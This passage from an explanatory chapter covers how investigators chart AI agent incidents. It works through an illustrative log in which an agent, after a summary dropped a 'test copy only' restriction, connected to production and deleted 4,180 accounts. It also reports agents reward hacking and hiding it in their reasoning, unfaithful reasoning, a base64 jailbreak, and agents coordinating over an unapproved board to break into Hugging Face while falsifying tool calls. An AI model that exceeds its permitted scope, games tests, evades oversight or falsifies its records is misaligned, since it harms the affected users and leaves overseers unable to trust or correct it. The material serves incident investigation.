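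The split also places the loss event more exactly. In the deletion log, the agent issued the command at 09:03:26, and the harness logged the result three seconds later. The accounts disappeared at some point in between. With separate boxes for the command and the deletion, the chart can show a missing safeguard between them, such as a permission check. The matrix row for E22 combines the two as "Agent deleted 4,180 accounts from production database", which is adequate shorthand for a manager, but the working chart should use two boxes. A call that only reads data does not normally need an effect box, unless it did harm by disclosing something confidential.

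The Savannah River incident shows why investigators need to check the content of an observation. The control software did receive the supervisor's false "running" signal, so the investigators could chart its arrival as an event. If they had charted "Impellers started" from that signal, they would have recorded an event that never happened. Similarly, the harness returned the message "3,950 accounts restored" in record 25 at 09:05:02, but investigators need to check the database's own log to find out how many accounts came back.

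Standing conditions usually begin with an event before the run. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of xAI's chatbot Grok. Ezell and colleagues describe how Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A chart would show the change as a dated event and the changed prompt as a condition of every later conversation until someone changed it again.

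A new model version works in the same way, but the oval can leave out much of what changed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. An outside investigator could put "Updated GPT-4o in use" in a solid oval, but would need OpenAI's records to go any further.

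Some standing conditions do not appear in the log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser and logs screenshots. The screenshots may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Drawing every standing condition would fill the chart with ovals, so most can stay in the matrix. But a condition that did not contribute to the incident may still belong on the chart. The Glasgow chapter calls such items contextual details and notes that they can help to establish that a factor was *not* significant. For example, if the company had not changed its model or harness for two months, an oval recording this would spare readers from wondering whether a recent update contributed.

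### Context as a condition

The model can access earlier steps only through its context, so a chart can treat remembered information as a passage of text that is either in the input or not. The oval should state the passage and the first and last model outputs for which the input contained it.

Steps are better than clock times for showing when a condition held. The configuration file with its address labels arrived at 09:00:06 in record 4, but the first output it could have influenced was record 5, fourteen seconds later. The last was record 13, because the harness replaced the file's contents with a summary before the next output. So the oval would contain "Context contained labels for both addresses (records 5–13)". The oval only needs to show when the text was in the context, not how it dropped out.

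Text can also stay in the context after it is out of date. In the short disk-space log, the harness returned a figure of 12 GB free. If another program then filled the disk, that figure would remain in the context, and the model could keep generating commands suited to a disk with free space. The figure was correct when the harness returned it, so only comparing it with a later reading would show that it had become a harmful condition.

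Engineers knew this kind of fault long before language models. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report that a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory completed in March 2000, traces the lander's probable engine shutdown to a single stored value. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds, and if one of them signalled touchdown twice in a row, it set a flag for that leg to "true". It was supposed to use this information only in the last 40 metres of the descent. The probable sequence was as follows:

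| Time after entry | Probable event | Live sensor | Stored flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 4 min 13 s | Legs unfolded, and the jolt triggered a sensor for two readings | Touchdown | True |
| Over the next minute | Vibration died away | No touchdown | True |
| About 5 min 16 s | Radar detected the 40-metre altitude, and software checked the sensor | No touchdown, so the sensor passed | True |
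| Just afterwards | Software shut down the engines | No touchdown | True |

The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. Casani (2000), the board's chair, said in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that without its engines the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

At 40 metres, the software's safeguard rejected any sensor that was signalling touchdown at that moment, but it did not check the flag stored earlier. The sensor was reading correctly again by then, so it passed, and the software still treated the old flag as valid. The software for NASA's next lander had one extra line, which reset the flag to "false" before each new pair of readings. An investigator of an agent incident can look for the same weakness. A test that confirms that a database tool works today does not show that a result from that tool is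 reliable after an hour in the context.

The system requirements included a sentence that ruled out any use of the touchdown data above 12 metres (later 40). Engineers left that sentence out when they carried the requirements over into the flight software specification, and JPL suggests that the omission may be why the programmers never reset the flag. The summary in record 15 similarly left out "test copy only". In both cases, everyone downstream worked from a shorter or derived text that was missing the original's restriction.

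The evidence that the flag was set came from ground tests. False signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings. JPL also unfolded the next lander's legs twice at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg would have set the flag. Engineers had discovered the problem by accident, when one of them pressed a touchdown button too early in a test, let go, and saw the engines cut out anyway. Because there is no telemetry from the descent, the flag's value is inferred, so an ECF chart would show "Touchdown flag set to true" as a condition lasting about a minute, in an oval with a dashed outline.

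The lander's software was certain to shut down the engines when the flag was "true", the sensor was healthy and the lander was at 40 metres, but an agent's language model may generate different outputs from the same context. A solid oval for a context condition therefore establishes only what text was in the input. Investigators need other evidence to determine whether the text influenced the output.

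### Why "decided" and "believed" do not belong in a solid box

Describing agents in mental terms causes problems on a chart, though it does little harm in conversation. "Agent believed that 10.0.4.20 was a test database" describes a state, so it can't be an event. "Agent decided to use production" looks more like an event, but the log contains no separate record of a decision, only a proposal in record 16 and a command in record 17.

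Older charts include beliefs. The one for the Savannah River incident includes the supervisor's and operator's belief that the impellers were operable. Investigators could interview both people, compare their answers with each other and with the shift records, and press them on any differences. An investigator can also question a model, but the answer will be a new output from a new context. The model can access the earlier run only through the text the investigator supplies, so its answer is closer to an outsider's interpretation of the log than to a memory.

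The stronger objection to these verbs is that they can shift the blame. The harness had removed the labels five seconds before the agent proposed trying the second address, so the model's input contained two bare addresses and a note that the first had timed out. If the chart has a box reading "Agent believed that 10.0.4.20 was a test database", a reader will probably conclude that the model made a mistake and needs better training. Separate boxes for the summary without labels and the proposal to try the second address, both of which have firm evidence, let the reader see that the harness may be at fault.

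Investigators can still classify errors. Ezell and colleagues sort what they call cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They define these as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour and do not assume a human-like mental state. In one of their examples, some AI systems refuse malicious requests in plain English but comply when a user encodes the same requests in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding, based on a pattern that testers can repeat.

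For a single incident, a classification of this kind is a conclusion, which Armstrong and colleagues allow in conditions but not in events. "Agent treated 10.0.4.20 as a substitute for the test address" could therefore go in a dashed oval if the chart is hard to follow without it. The verb "treated" describes the pattern in the outputs without claiming anything about what the agent believed.

### Written reasoning as testimony

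When the harness logs a model's written reasoning, the record looks like a statement of motive made at the moment of the act. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary investigation is a witness's notes made at the time. These are often better than an account given a week later, but they are still testimony, and investigators check them.

An agent's written reasoning is worth reading carefully. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI models that were prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. In one evaluation, an agent's reasoning included an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the tests meant to check its code. An investigator with only the final code might have taken the missing tests for an oversight.

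The same work also showed that when developers trained models with a penalty for writing about reward hacking, the models could learn to hide the behaviour. Reasoning without suspicious content may therefore mean that nothing was wrong, or that training had removed the signs from the text. The investigator should ask the developer whether it trained the model against the content of its reasoning. If it did, the absence of a bad motive from the text is very weak evidence that there was none.

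Two other problems need separate checks. First, the reasoning may not match the process that led to the output, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. The log may not reveal this, since a false explanation can read as smoothly as a true one. Second, the model may generate reasoning for one action and then take a different one. Wang, Li and colleagues cite an observation by Kwon and colleagues that language models often do this. The investigator can detect it from the log by comparing the reasoning with the tool call that follows. The mismatch belongs on the chart as two consecutive solid events, and the investigator doesn't need to decide which of them reflects the model's "real" intention.

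Better measurements would help less than one might hope. Suppose a developer could show that written reasoning matched the underlying process in 90 per cent of its tests (an invented figure). An investigator would still not know whether the run under investigation belonged to the other 10 per cent. Incidents are also a biased sample: they are the runs in which something went wrong, and the average over ordinary tasks may not apply to them. So it seems best to have a rule that does not depend on any particular rate:

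| What the investigator wants to chart | Evidence needed | Box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model generated certain reasoning | The exact text in the log | Solid event |
| A fact about the outside world that appears in the reasoning | A record from outside the model | Solid if that record confirms the fact; otherwise none |
| A reason for the next output | Text from before the output that fits both the context and the output | Dashed condition |
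| A reason that conflicts with the context or the output | None would be enough | None; chart the conflicting events instead |
| A reason that the model gave only afterwards | None would be enough | None; chart the later text as an event |

Suppose record 16 had included the sentence "The second address is probably a spare test server." The investigator can draw a solid event showing that the agent generated that sentence at 09:03:15. The sentence came before the connection, fits a context with two unlabelled addresses, and matches the next command, so it also supports a dashed oval such as "Agent treated 10.0.4.20 as a spare test server". It does not support a box about what the server was, and the configuration file in record 4 contradicts it on that point.

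Record 23 contains the statement that accounts-prod is the production database. The statement is not evidence that the agent "knew" this when it issued the deletion command in record 21, because the name accounts-prod first appeared in record 22, after the deletion. It shows only what the model could generate once that name was in its context.

Reruns can give firmer evidence than the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers prepare to give investigators access to the same model version, runtime environment and harness code if an incident is severe enough. Investigators could then run the step at record 16 many times with the original summary, and many times with the address labels put back. If the model often proposed 10.0.4.20 without the labels and hardly ever with them, that would be good evidence that the missing labels influenced it, whatever its reasoning contained.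 The engineer who let go of the touchdown button ran a similar test by accident.

### Twelve records from the deletion log

Records 1–4 and 15–22 cover the start of the run and the path from the summary to the deletion. The keys below reuse the record numbers, with a letter added where one record leads to two boxes of the same kind. For conditions, the second column lists the model outputs they applied to.

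| Key | Time or steps | Text in the box | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | 09:00:00 | User asked agent to delete accounts inactive for two years from test copy only | Rectangle |
| C1 | Records 2–13 | Context contained "test copy only" | Oval |
| E2 | 09:00:05 | Agent generated plan to find address, connect, count accounts and delete them | Rectangle |
| E3 | 09:00:05 | Agent requested contents of configuration file | Rectangle |
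| E4 | 09:00:06 | Harness returned configuration file to model | Rectangle |
| C4 | Records 5–13 | Context contained labels for both addresses | Oval |
| E15 | 09:03:10 | Harness replaced user's request and records 2–14 with a summary | Rectangle |
| C15a | Records 16–26 | Context contained summary with two unlabelled addresses | Oval |
| C15b | Records 16–26 | Context contained no restriction to test copy | Dashed oval |
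| E16 | 09:03:15 | Agent generated proposal to try 10.0.4.20 | Rectangle |
| E17 | 09:03:15 | Agent issued command to connect to 10.0.4.20 | Rectangle |
| E18a | 09:03:15–09:03:16 | Production database accepted connection | Rectangle |
| E18b | 09:03:16 | Harness returned "Connected" to model | Rectangle |
| E19 | 09:03:20 | Agent issued command to count accounts inactive for two years | Rectangle |
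| E20 | 09:03:21 | Harness returned a count of 4,180 accounts | Rectangle |
| E21 | 09:03:26 | Agent issued command to delete the counted accounts | Rectangle |
| C22 | Record 21; start date unknown | Agent's credentials permitted deletion on production database | Oval |
| E22a | 09:03:26–09:03:29 | Production database deleted 4,180 accounts | Rectangle |
| E22b | 09:03:29 | Harness returned "4,180 accounts deleted on host accounts-prod" | Rectangle |

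The 12 records lead to 19 boxes: 14 events and 5 conditions. Each record gives one event. The connection and the deletion each add a second event for their effect on the database. The two calls that only read data, one for the configuration file and one for the count, add no second event.

The deletion has a solid outline because 230 accounts are still missing from production, which is evidence from outside the log. The connection can have one too, since the agent could not have deleted anything on that database without connecting to it. The figure of 4,180 is less certain because it comes from two results of the same database tool, so their agreement is weak evidence. The analyst should mark the number as unconfirmed in the matrix until the database's audit log arrives.

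C15b is the only dashed shape on the chart, because the investigators still need the exact input for record 16 to rule out a second copy of the restriction in the standing instructions. If they find one, they will have to remove C15b and add a condition stating that the restriction was still in the input when the model generated the proposal.

The credentials have a solid oval because the deletion could not have succeeded without them. The model version has no oval because none of the twelve records contains it. The investigators will need the company's change records to find the version and the start date of C22.

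## Choosing the primary line and placing secondary events

The investigator has charted twelve records as 19 boxes so far and still has to decide where each box goes. The most important choice is which boxes form the primary event line, because many readers will follow that line and skim the rest.

### Working back from the deletion

The investigator starts at the loss event, here the deletion (E22a), and asks what it needed in order to happen and which earlier event supplied that. The investigator then places the earlier event to the left and repeats the question for it. A change in an outside system usually needed a command, and a model output usually needed some text in the context.

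| Event | What it needed | Where that came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E22a: production database deleted 4,180 accounts | A delete command and an open connection | E21 and E18a |
| E21: agent issued delete command | An instruction to delete, and a result showing that it was connected | E15 and E18b |
| E18a: production database accepted connection | A command to connect | E17 |
| E16 and E17: agent proposed 10.0.4.20 and issued command to connect | The address, and the information that the first address had failed | E15 |
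| E15: harness wrote summary | The user's request, the configuration file and the five timeouts | E1, E4 and records 5–14 |

The primary line therefore goes from the user's request through the configuration file, the failed connections and the summary to the deletion. It continues to the right of the deletion with the restore and the report to the user, and ends in a dashed box for the moment a person learned of the loss.

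The delete command did not depend on the count of accounts (E19 and E20), so the count belongs on a secondary line below the primary line. NERC advises investigators to keep such boxes while they are still gathering evidence, unless the boxes are clearly unrelated, so the count stays on the working chart and the team can trim it later.

Another secondary line, above, shows two events from before the run, the grant of production credentials and the creation of the file with both addresses. Their boxes stay dashed until the company's change records arrive.

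DOE's 1995 guide allows two layouts. In the first, a single chain leads to the loss and conditions feed into it. In the second, several chains develop side by side and merge. NERC's power-line chart uses a single chain. The technician cut the power to a tripping relay at about 15:00 on Friday and left the substation an hour later. The fault came at 02:47 on Saturday, after an insulator failed. The technician's departure didn't cause the fault, so the arrow between them shows only which came first. The chart could instead have used two chains, one for the technician and one for the insulator, that merged where breakers at the far ends of four lines opened and cut off the substation. That would have made it easier to see that the outage required both the unpowered relay and the failed insulator.

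The deletion log suits a single chain. A separate chain for the harness would contain only one important event, the compaction.

### Whether the compaction is a primary event

The definitions do not settle which line the compaction belongs on. The dump truck chart offers a case for the secondary line. In that chart, parking the truck is a secondary event, and it affected the accident only through conditions that lasted until the next day. The compaction also had its effect through lasting conditions (C15a and C15b). In addition, harnesses routinely compact long contexts, usually without harm.

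The case for putting the summary (E15) on the primary line seems stronger. The summary was the input for the next model output and, apart from the standing instructions and the list of tools, the only way anything from the first three minutes could influence the deletion. Without it, the line would jump from the fifth timeout to the proposal to try 10.0.4.20, a gap that the test for missing steps is meant to catch. So E15 goes on the primary line, and the decisions behind it, such as who wrote the harness's rules for summaries and whether anyone tested them, go on a secondary line that leads into it.

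Both versions of the chart have the same boxes and the same evidence, but a reader would probably come away with different causes:

| Place of E15 | The primary line in brief | What a reader is likely to conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary line | User asked for deletion on test copy only → test database timed out five times → agent proposed second address → agent connected to production → production database deleted accounts | The agent disregarded its instructions, and the company needs a better model or a stricter prompt |
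| Primary line | User asked for deletion on test copy only → test database timed out five times → harness replaced request with summary → agent proposed second address → agent connected to production → production database deleted accounts | The harness dropped the restriction, and the company needs better summaries |

Putting E15 on the primary line does not prove the second conclusion. If the standing instructions did repeat the restriction, the compaction would stay where it is because it still supplied the two bare addresses. The reader would, however, have good reason to re-examine the model. Both versions also keep the credentials off the primary line, so a company that reads only that line could easily leave them unchanged.

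### The objection to chains of events

The engineer Nancy Leveson considers this kind of dependence on the investigator's choices a basic weakness of event chains. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that the first event in a chain is arbitrary because an investigator can always add an earlier one. In practice, investigators stop where the explanation looks familiar, where they know of a remedy, or where the information runs out.

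She also argues that people can agree on the events and still disagree on the cause. Her example is the American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew accepted an approach that used a radio beacon called Rozo, and a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer. In the computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but the cause could be the pilot's haste, the crew's failure to verify the course, or a chart that used "R" for Rozo when the computer did not. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and the chain of events gives no reason to prefer one.

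The usual reply is that an ECF chart shows conditions and systemic factors as well as a chain of events. On an ECF chart of the Cali crash, the mismatch between the printed navigation chart and the computer would be an oval connected to the pilot's entry, and the airline's training could be placed further out.

This reply answers the charge that the method ignores everything except events. It is less convincing against the charge of arbitrariness, because somebody still chooses the ovals and decides how far to extend the chart. For the deletion log, a chart that starts at 09:00:00 is mostly about the agent and the harness, while one that starts with the grant of credentials is at least as much about the company. Leveson's own method, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control, so an investigator using it asks why the people and systems responsible for enforcing a limit did not enforce it.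 That question would lead quickly to the credentials. An investigator using an ECF chart can ask it too, and should at least record why the chart starts where it does.

### When several things happen at once

A single line also implies that events happened one after another, which often isn't true of agents. Many models can request several tool calls in one output, and the harness may run them at the same time. Suppose the agent in the deletion log had requested the count and the deletion together. The log might list the count first, but its result could not have influenced the deletion command, because the model generated both commands before it saw either result. The chart should show them as parallel rectangles that branch from that output and merge at the next one, which the model generates with both results in its context.

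A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task. It normally has its own context and often its own log, so it gets its own secondary line. One arrow goes from the assignment to the sub-agent's first output, and another goes from its report back to the parent. Investigators should compare the text of the assignment with the original request, since the assignment can omit "test copy only", just as the compaction did.

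A *background job* is a program that a tool call starts and that keeps running after the call returns. The chart should name the job as the subject of whatever it does later, with an arrow from the call that started it. A job can act many hours after that call. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced one message from the incident to a job that an agent had started many hours before. The message came about three and a half hours after the last entry in that agent's transcript, which had probably been cut short. An investigator who looked only for an agent's output at that time would have found nothing.

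### What "happened before" means

Log order is a poor guide to influence when several agents are running. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave a better rule in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined "happened before", written →, without using clocks:

1. If *a* and *b* occur in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
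3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two different events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. Neither could then have influenced the other, whatever the clocks show.

Here is an invented example with two agents that edit a shared price list. The file server counts as a third process.

| Event | Time | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 10:00:02 | Agent A received version 7 of the list |
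| b₁ | 10:00:05 | Agent B received version 7 of the list |
| a₂ | 10:00:09 | Agent A sent a list with one price corrected |
| s₁ | 10:00:10 | File server stored Agent A's list as version 8 |
| b₂ | 10:00:12 | Agent B sent a list with one product added |
| s₂ | 10:00:13 | File server stored Agent B's list as version 9 |

Version 9 lacks the corrected price. The first rule gives a₁ → a₂, b₁ → b₂ and s₁ → s₂, the second gives a₂ → s₁ and b₂ → s₂, and the third gives a₂ → s₂. No path leads from a₂ to b₂, so Agent B could not have used the correction, even though it sent its list three seconds after Agent A. An arrow from a₂ to b₂ would suggest that Agent B saw the corrected price and removed it. The correct chart has two chains that merge at s₂, and it directs attention to the server, which let Agent B's list, based on version 7, overwrite version 8.

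If Agent B had also received version 8 at 10:00:11, every time in the table would stay the same, but there would be a path from a₂ through s₁ to b₂. The corrected price would have been in Agent B's context when the model generated the new list, and the investigator would have to ask why the output left it out.

Lamport's relation shows only that one event *could* have influenced another, so an arrow for actual influence needs more evidence. The relation can also miss messages that travel outside the recorded system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend and asks them to enter another request on a different computer. The Hugging Face incident had the same problem on a large scale. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through a message board that nobody had approved. An investigator who assumed they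 were isolated would have treated related actions as concurrent.

The incident also shows that an earlier event may not have caused a similar later one. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, where others could leave messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent came up with the idea independently. Its reasoning referred to introducing a new convention. The order of the two events therefore doesn't justify an arrow between them. The earliest clear case of copying that they found came later, when an agent inspected somebody else's mailbox and then made its own, and the record of that inspection justifies an arrow.

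### Benner's charts with one row per actor

When there are several actors, the investigator can replace the single primary line with Ludwig Benner's multilinear events sequencing. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, the next chapter of the Glasgow textbook, describes it in detail. Each event is a block that names an actor, an action and a time. Each actor has a row, and all the rows share a time axis along the bottom. ECF charts show the order of events but have no time scale, so a reader who wants to know what everyone was doing at 15:30 may have to search dozens of boxes.

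The method has seven steps:

1. Set the boundaries of the incident.
2. Write the event blocks.
3. Place them by actor and time.
4. Add the conditions that made events more likely, with arrows.
5. Check the order within each row, and whether the earlier events were necessary and sufficient for the later ones.
6. Draw the causal links and look for rival explanations.
7. Mark the places where a change could prevent a recurrence.

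An actor can be a machine, a tire or even water, so a harness or a database qualifies easily.

The chapter applies the method to a fire aboard the bulk carrier *Nanticoke* on 20 July 1999. An engineer cleaned a fuel filter on a generator and tested it for leaks at about 15:00. The chief engineer inspected the generator at 15:15 and found nothing wrong. A fire drill followed, and the chief engineer and an assistant kept watch from a control room where they could not see the generator directly. Some time after the inspection, fuel escaped from the filter and caught fire. The chief engineer discovered the smoke shortly after the drill ended at 16:00. Separate rows make it easy to see what the crew was doing while the fuel could have been leaking, whereas on a single line the drill would probably look like a digression.

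Benner's charts have no symbol for "or", which is a problem in the same case because investigators could not tell whether the fuel touched an uncovered exhaust manifold or an exposed tap on the cylinder head. The chapter avoids the problem by naming the whole generator as the actor, but this is vague. The time axis is another limitation, because a chart needs more than one scale if one decision came months before a series of events a few seconds apart.

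Benner's way of setting the boundaries partly answers Leveson. An incident starts with a *perturbation*, a change that disturbs a stable activity, and the activity then fails to adapt. In the deletion log, the perturbation would probably be the first timeout, at 09:00:50. This starting point is less arbitrary than the start of the log, but it leaves out the credentials, which had been a danger for as long as they existed. According to the chapter, some organisations also never have a stable state to disturb. Its example is NASA's 1998 Mars missions, during which the relationship between the contractor and JPL kept changing.

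Benner and his colleagues later dropped conditions from the method. They argued that a condition stays the same until some action changes it, so a chart needs only the actions. An agent's context does work this way, since text stays in it until the harness removes it. But without conditions on the chart, a reader would have to work out from the earlier events whether "test copy only" was in the input at record 16, so it seems better to keep the condition ovals for agent incidents.

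On a multilinear chart of the deletion, the user, the agent, the harness and the two databases would each have a row. The compaction would go in the harness's row at 09:03:10, and the investigators wouldn't have to decide whether it was primary. However, the reader would get less help in finding the main sequence of events. An ECF chart is easier to follow when there is one agent and one clear sequence. A multilinear chart is better when several agents act at the same time, when the overlap may explain the loss, or when the investigators can't yet justify putting one actor at the centre.

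### An incident with 1,200 agents

The Hugging Face incident is far too large for either chart in its ordinary form. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues, a team of three, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between.

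The team first had to rebuild the order of events. They searched for points where a tool had returned the real time to an agent, and estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. To test this, they hid about 139,000 known times and compared them with the estimates. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test over-represented stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. On a chart, estimated times need a margin of error, and an arrow between two agents needs a message that one sent and the other read.

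The team also had to find out how much was missing from its transcripts. The first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. When the team sampled 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and it could find the writer of only three of those. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, the team took a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely writer for six more. An investigator can run this check before drawing the chart, and it gives a much better idea of coverage than counting transcripts.

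To make the messages manageable, the team sorted them by type and by project. An AI model produced 56 categories of work, which the team combined into a few broad groups. They merged two of those groups because the model could not reliably distinguish them. They used smaller samples for particular questions. For example, in 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents had received assignments directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent.

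Wijk and colleagues could establish the main sequence from this material by day and often by hour. They estimated that the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. They concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from an effort to learn how the test's scoring worked. Other boxes would stay open, such as the one for a large group of agents that stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The team suspected an outside process but did not know the cause. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments, so a solid box would sometimes need evidence from outside the transcript.

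The team relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They found errors in its work and could not rule out deception. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change in future investigations.

Two of the team's diagrams suggest how to chart an incident of this size. One gives each agent a thin line for the period when it was active, with colours marking when it found the board, first wrote to it and joined the attack. The other is in effect a multilinear chart with a primary line. It follows a single project over three days, shows only some of the agents involved and highlights the path that led to the final result.

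An investigator could combine the two approaches. The overview would show group events on its primary line, such as "About 700 agents joined attack", with the count and time interval in the box. A separate chart for each turning point would give each of the few agents involved its own row. The investigator would have to identify those agents first, which can take longer than expected. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

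## Charting retries and loops

The five failed connections in the deletion log take up ten of its 26 records, and in a longer run an agent may repeat one command hundreds of times. An investigator can *unroll* the repetition by drawing every attempt, or *fold* it into one box with a count and a time interval. Unrolling a long series makes the rest of the chart hard to find, but folding it can hide the attempt that mattered. Investigators of industrial accidents faced the same choice long before there were AI agents.

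### Seven attempts in one box

The chart of the 1987 Savannah River incident, in the handbook by Armstrong and colleagues, has a folded box at its centre. During start-up, the control system prompted the evening operator to set the switchgear for two of the mixing vessels to "normal feed". The operator checked the wrong switchgear. The labels were unclear, several units looked alike, and the right one was hidden behind other equipment. As a result, the impellers in one vessel could not turn, however many times anyone tried to start the cycle.

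| Time | What happened | On the chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 5:50 pm to 11:45 pm | Evening operator made seven attempts to start the cycle | One rectangle |
| On each attempt | Control system generated an impeller failure message | One oval |
| 11:30 pm | Evening shift tried to phone an engineer and could not reach one | A rectangle on the next page |
| Midnight | Shift changed | One rectangle |
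| After midnight | Night operator made two attempts | One rectangle |
| After that | Supervisor put the control system into "tune" mode, took alarm points off scan and entered a false "running" signal | Three rectangles |

Folding the seven attempts was partly reasonable, because the switchgear stayed in the wrong position and the same message came back each time, so seven boxes would have looked almost identical. But the fold hides three things an investigator might want to know.

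One is a change in the alarms. After "an initial attempt", the evening operator took the alarm point for the vessel off scan, which suppressed the visible and audible alarms and left only a message at the console and printer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the silence may have led staff to think the problem had gone away. It is unclear from the handbook whether the initial attempt was one of the seven. If it was, the box combines one attempt made with an alarm and six made with only a message.

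Folding the attempts into one box also hides the supervisor, who had to turn a key on the console for every attempt. The box therefore contains at least seven approvals, each a chance to look up what the failure message meant. The investigators recorded in an oval that the "Supervisor allowed multiple attempts" without checking the reference procedure, and they marked this as a causal factor. An agent's log can contain the same pattern if the harness requires a person to approve each tool call. A folded box that names only the agent would omit that person.

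The 11:30 phone call happened during the period the folded box covers, but the chart shows it to the right of the box. Someone reading from left to right would conclude that the shift stopped trying and then asked for help, when the attempts actually continued until 11:45.

The investigators were right not to count the supervisor's false signal as another attempt to start the cycle, though it could look like one. A box reading "Operators made ten attempts, and the last succeeded" would be nearly accurate but would leave out how the incident happened. The night shift had heard from the evening shift that everything was "OK", and nobody rechecked the switchgear. A speed readout seemed to confirm that the impellers were turning, but it showed the speed of the motor-generator set that powered them.

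### A manoeuvre that added up

The failed attempts at Savannah River left the vessel much as it was, but each repetition on the Mars Climate Orbiter did a little damage. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and from time to time fired its thrusters to remove the momentum that had built up in the wheels. NASA's investigators found that it did this 10 to 14 times more often than the navigation team had expected. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the asymmetric solar panels, and the project had decided against flipping the craft 180 degrees every 24 hours, which would have helped cancel the effect.

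Software on the ground gave the thrusters' performance in pounds of force, while the navigation software expected newtons. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so every manoeuvre put a small error into the estimated trajectory. After nine months the spacecraft arrived at Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned, and NASA lost it.

The Glasgow chapter charts all these manoeuvres as a single event, with their frequency in a condition above it. A secondary line shows the decisions on the panels and on flipping the craft. This layout explains well why there were so many manoeuvres. It shows less clearly how the harm grew, because the reader has to work out that the same error entered the calculation repeatedly. A second oval with the size of the trajectory error at launch and on arrival would have shown this without adding rectangles.

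Agents can build up harm in the same way. Suppose an agent raises a spending limit by 10 per cent each time a supplier rejects its order. After ten rejections the limit is about 2.6 times its original size, though no single step looks alarming. A box that gives only the number of attempts, or describes only one of them, would hide this growth.

### Why an unrolled chart has no loops

A flow chart would normally show a retry as an arrow back to an earlier box. The 1978 guide to ECF charts has no symbol for a loop, and a chart of dated events never needs one.

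The unrolled chart has no cycles, however repetitive the run was, because its arrows follow the order of the run given earlier, σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ). Each state *s* and each action *a* has a step number. An arrow can run from a state to a later action, or from an action to the state it produced. A path could return to its starting point only if an arrow led back to an earlier step, and none does.

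A backward arrow appears only when somebody removes the step numbers. Take two failed connections:

s₀ → a₁ → s₁ → a₂ → s₂

If the investigator labels all three states "not connected" and both actions "connect", the five boxes merge into two, with an arrow in each direction between them. The loop comes from the labels, because the run only moved forward in time.

For an agent, the labels usually leave out part of the state. The state before each step consists of the outside systems (*e*) and the context (*c*), so sᵢ = (eᵢ, cᵢ). After a failed connection, the database may be unchanged, so e₁ = e₀. But the context now contains the command and the timeout, so c₁ differs from c₀. By the third attempt, it contains two timeouts. The full state almost never repeats, except when the harness retries a failed request without passing the failure to the model or resets the context.

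An investigator who combines an agent's attempts into one box is assuming that the differences between their contexts did not matter. The investigator may well be right, but should have a reason for thinking so. Using a backward arrow involves the same assumption and also omits the number of attempts and their times, so a box that includes both is the better way to combine them.

### Whether earlier errors lead to more errors

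If a model's error rate stays the same throughout a run, attempt 50 is much like attempt 2, and folding the attempts together loses little information. Folding is riskier if errors in the context make further errors more likely.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main tests, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without written reasoning.

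All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A constant error rate would then allow long runs. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

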